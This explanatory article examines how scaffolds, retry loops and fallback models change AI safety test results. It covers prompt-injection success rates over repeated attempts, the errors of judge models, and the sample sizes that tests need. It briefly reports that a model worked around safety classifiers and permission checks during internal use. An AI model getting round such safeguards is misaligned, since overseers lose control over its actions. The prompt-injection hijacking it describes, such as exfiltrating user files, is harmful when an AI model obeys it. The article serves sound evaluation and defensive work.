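Scaffolds do not make models less safe in general. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six leading models in four configurations, collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, known as ReAct, it could reason in steps and use three simple tools. In the third, a critic (the same model with different instructions) assessed the answer, and the model could revise it once. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results.

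The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refused the right requests. Answering directly, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time. The table shows the change with each scaffold, in percentage points:

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
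| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from changing the question. Three of the four test sets were multiple choice, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options from its parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. In a test on 50 questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but 4 with a version that showed the full question at every step.

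The averages also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could not have predicted either change from the scaffold's design, so Gringras recommends testing every combination of model and scaffold.

None of the four configurations retried refusals. ReAct called the model again only after the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of cases. The critic checked for unsafe or false content, so it was more likely to produce a refusal than to overturn one. Five of the six models ran at temperature 0, where a second attempt would rarely differ from the first. The study is good evidence against the claim that all scaffolds erode safety, but it does not test the narrower claim that loops that reject refusals do.

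Its refusal test shows how an overall score could hide the effect of such a loop. The model should answer 375 of the 500 prompts and refuse the other 125, which are dangerous. Map-reduce raised the average score on this test by 8.4 points, partly by making some models refuse less. GPT-5.2's false refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of the dangerous prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which means it failed to refuse 14 more of them.

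Harmless and dangerous prompts need separate scores, because an overall score can rise even when the model loses correct refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 150 harmless prompts and rightly refuses 120 dangerous ones. A loop that overturns a fifth of each set of refusals gains 30 correct answers and loses 24 correct refusals, so the overall score rises.

Gringras treated a change as negligible if it was reliably smaller than 2 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for a bias test on which models score around 90%, but far too loose for harmful compliance. In the earlier example with a safety check that blocks nine in ten harmful answers, ten attempts raised harmful output from 0.2% to 1.8%, a ninefold increase that would count as negligible because it is only 1.6 points.

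### Tests that count attempts

Tests of prompt injection already report results for repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. An attacker hid instructions in the material the agent read. On a single attempt, the agent carried out the five malicious tasks tested, such as running a harmful program or sending out the user's files, in an average of 57% of cases. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

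If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, three attempts would have succeeded in 92% of cases and 25 in practically all. The actual figure was 80%, so about a fifth of cases resisted every attempt. Better attacks made a larger difference than repetition. In one of the simulated workplaces, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one designed for this model succeeded 81% of the time.

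CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because an average gives sending an innocuous email the same weight as stealing a user's files. The same applies to refusals, because a loop that overturns a few refusals about copyright is a smaller problem than one that overturns a single refusal about a weapon.

Anthropic has published several results of this kind for its own models. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Given the first figure, the success rate could be at most 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate was therefore close to the limit after ten attempts but well below it after a hundred, as one would expect once attacks had already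 succeeded on the easy cases.

For Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card (the company's account of its tests) that an attack on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

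Newer models do much better on another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests indirect prompt injection. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic lists the earlier test, on which the rate for Opus 4.5 was 33.6%, as Gray Swan's "Agent Red Teaming" benchmark, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

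An average over single attacks is less useful than a success rate after repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's average success rate of 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol processed. Given that average, the success rate after ten attempts at each case could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing that rate.

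CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack worked against each model, but with so many attempts, that result barely distinguishes a good model from a poor one. The contest's evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is more useful for testing fallback chains. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a test of a chain has to include any weaker backup model.

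These tests cover planted instructions, not harmful requests from users, but retry loops matter for both. If a scaffold reruns a failed step and the agent rereads the page with the planted instructions, the attacker gets another attempt without doing anything more.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent's later success may not make up for an earlier mistake. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested agents that pick a tool from a large catalogue that outsiders can add to. Each trial had ten rounds, and in each round a language model added five misleading tools, taking into account the agent's previous choice. The agent passed only if it chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

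From 1,000 trials with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated an upper bound on the pass rate at 95% confidence. It was about 20% both when the misleading tools carried labels such as "official" and when near-copies crowded out the right tool. These results are low partly because an agent had to choose correctly in all ten rounds to pass. An agent with an independent 85% chance of choosing correctly in each round would pass only 20% of the time.

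Yeon and colleagues defend the strict rule for irreversible calls, such as one with administrator rights that exposes data. For tasks where the agent can recover, they also define a looser rule that allows retries. The agent passes if it eventually chooses a suitable tool without making an unsafe call along the way. An agent that picks a useless tool before a good one therefore fails only the strict rule, while one that leaks data before picking a good tool fails both.

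How a tester should score refusals depends on whether discarded attempts can cause harm. If a chat service generates ten drafts and shows the user one, the other nine do little harm, so the tester should count harmful final answers. An agent, however, may email a customer list on its first attempt, hit an error at a later step, start again and then refuse. A tester who checked only the last output would record a correct refusal. For agents, the tester has to count a request as a failure if any attempt had a harmful effect.

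### Judges that make mistakes

Repeated attempts magnify the errors of the judge. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful answer, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The chance that the judge flags an attempt is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the model always refuses, *p* is zero and every response the judge flags is an error. If *f* is 1% and errors are independent between attempts, the judge wrongly flags about 10% of requests within ten attempts and 63% within 100. A tester could easily mistake these errors for a successful attack.

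Real judges can be much worse. Biroli had 500 answers from Qwen 2.5 3B checked by hand, with the judges' verdicts hidden. The first judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of all answers as harmful, but only 14% of its flags were correct. The HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%, and 79% of its flags were correct. When both judges flagged an answer, they were correct 88% of the time.

The stricter judge is not better in every respect. Multiplying these rates suggests that Granite correctly flagged about 0.6% of all answers and HarmBench about 0.2%, so HarmBench missed most of the harmful answers that Granite caught. The audit also found that 3% of the answers both judges had passed were harmful. Nearly all answers fell into that group, so the two judges together may have missed more harmful answers than they caught. This holds even at 1%, the lower end of Biroli's margin of error, provided that the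 audited answers were typical.

A person should read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. For 300 requests with ten attempts each, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers would produce about 30 false alarms, which would take about an hour to read at two minutes each. Requiring two judges to agree would reduce that work but miss more harmful answers.

Keyword detectors add their own errors. Gringras scored the same 11,622 answers with a keyword detector and a judge model, and their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests appeared to weaken by 14.2 points under the keyword detector but improve by 3.6 points under the judge. Relying on the detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

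The software that reads the answers can also distort the results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post about an earlier version of the study, reports that the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes once ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed them to be. The post also describes a parsing bug in the scaffolding study that produced a false gap of 48 points. A retry loop may contain a parser too, so a tester should read some raw outputs before trusting any difference between the loop's results and the bare model's.

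### Refusals that look like inability

In a test of what a model can do, a refusal usually scores zero. UK AISI warns that this score is indistinguishable from a real failure at the task. A model that refuses every question about hacking may therefore look harmless even if it is highly skilled at it, and someone could use that skill if a retry loop or a jailbreak later overturns the refusals.

Testers of Fable 5 had to choose how to score refusals. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included those answers, so its score measures a mixture of two models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also found that the model refused nearly all questions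 on biology and cybersecurity.

The blended score measures what a customer gets from the whole system, and the other score measures how much of that Fable 5 provides by itself, so the two together are more informative than either alone. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do if it did not refuse, so a tester who wants to know that needs a version without the safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes this separation. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, and the card specifies which one Anthropic used for each test. It also has a section on how fallback affects the model's measured behaviour.

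### Comparing the loop on and off

To measure the effect of a retry loop, a developer can send the same requests through the product once with the loop on and once with both retries and fallback disabled. Everything else should match the deployed product, including the model version, system prompt, temperature, tools, classifiers and length limits. A third run with the bare model shows how much of any difference comes from the rest of the scaffold. Without that run, the developer might think the loop caused a drop in refusals that was due to tools.

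The test needs both harmful and legitimate requests. The legitimate ones should include some that look dangerous, because those are the requests on which the loop can do good. An invented result with 300 of each might look like this:

| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on the first attempt | 12 | 255 |
| Refused at first, answered after a retry | 14 | 6 |
| Refused on every attempt | 274 | 39 |

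Here ASR@1 is 4% and the rate at the deployed limit is 8.7%. The loop overturned a larger share of false refusals (6 of 45, or 13%) than of justified ones (14 of 288, or 5%), but whether it helps the product overall depends on how many real users send harmful requests. A person should check the 20 overturned refusals, since test sets contain mislabelled requests and a rewording loop may have turned a harmful request into a harmless one.

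Using the same requests in both runs makes the comparison more precise. If the developer had tested two separate groups of 300 harmful requests and found 12 harmful answers in one and 26 in the other, the 95% range for the difference would be about 1 to 9 percentage points. With the same requests in both runs, the 14 overturned refusals give a range of about 3 to 8 points.

If the loop makes its attempts one at a time, a single run can give both results, because the first attempt is what the user would have received without the loop. The developer should also record the attempt on which each harmful answer appeared, which gives the success rate for every lower limit. If 12 of the 14 appeared on the second or third attempt, reducing the limit from ten to three would barely improve safety, but removing retries would prevent at least those 12.

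A tester has to count attempts from the requests actually sent, because retry layers can multiply the number set in the developer's own code. The agent may also find its own way around a block. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Turning off the scaffold's retries would not stop this behaviour, so a tester has to look for it in the agent's actions.

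### How many attempts a test needs

Showing that a loop is safe takes many more attempts than showing that it is unsafe. Suppose a developer wants the chance of a harmful answer within ten attempts to stay below 1%. For independent attempts, this requires

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ < 0.01

which gives *p* < 0.1%, approximately. If *p* were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in *n* attempts would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 0.1%.

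One harmful answer raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Yeon and colleagues used the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson method, to obtain their ceilings. The requirement grows in proportion to the attempt limit:

| Attempt limit | Highest acceptable chance per attempt | Attempts needed without a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 300 |
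| 3 | 0.33% | about 900 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

In every row, the last column is about 300 times the attempt limit, so the developer can instead test 300 complete runs of the loop. If none produces a harmful answer, the result supports the same conclusion. This method is better for most products because it doesn't require the attempts within a run to be independent. It therefore works for self-correction and for loops that take the refusal as input, where the usual formula fails.

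The choice of requests determines what the result covers. If all 300 runs use one request, the developer learns only about that request. Drawing a different request at random from a collection for each run gives a result that applies to the average over the collection, but a few requests could still be very easy. If one request in 200 always succeeded, 300 random draws would miss all of them 22% of the time. An attacker would look for exactly those requests, so the most dangerous subjects need many runs for each request.

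Testing fifty dangerous requests with 300 runs each, and up to ten attempts per run, could take 150,000 attempts. Forecasts from fewer attempts can help evaluators decide which requests need the full test, but they do not replace it where a single success would be catastrophic.

A judge that misses harmful answers also weakens the conclusion. If it catches only half of them, the developer can conclude from 3,000 attempts without a flag only that *p* is below 0.2%, and needs 6,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. Biroli's audit suggests that some judges may catch fewer than half.

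The same calculation applies when a published test reports no successful attacks. The Decoder also reports that no attack on a browser agent using Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result is excellent for a product that faces a few attacks, but it isn't enough to rely on for one that faces thousands.

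### What official guidance asks

According to Gringras, neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST AI 800-2, US guidance on evaluating AI, requires safety tests of a model inside a scaffold. The NIST document was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. Gringras's claim about Europe covers only the Act, not the more detailed code of practice for general-purpose models that accompanies it.

Anthropic's framework for complying with that code and with a Californian law includes tests by outside evaluators. The company says the evaluators may examine versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. These tests cover differences between versions, but not necessarily a customer's retry loop.

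Gringras credits Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with using scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but says they still measure bias, sycophancy and truthfulness on the bare model. The most direct advice on repeated attempts comes from CAISI, which said in January 2025 that testing several attempts may give a more realistic estimate of the risk when an attacker can try many times. This is non-binding technical advice about hijacking, and it does not mention loops that developers build themselves.

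Requiring model companies to test every scaffold would be unworkable, because customers build too many and change them too often. But a company can publish how often harmful requests succeed after one, three, ten and a hundred attempts, as Anthropic already does for some prompt injections. A customer whose software only resends requests could then look up the rate for its own retry limit, if it uses similar settings. Customers whose software rewords requests, or passes them to another company's model, would have to run their own tests. With a limit of three attempts, 300 runs would take at most 900 calls to the model, which even a small developer can afford.
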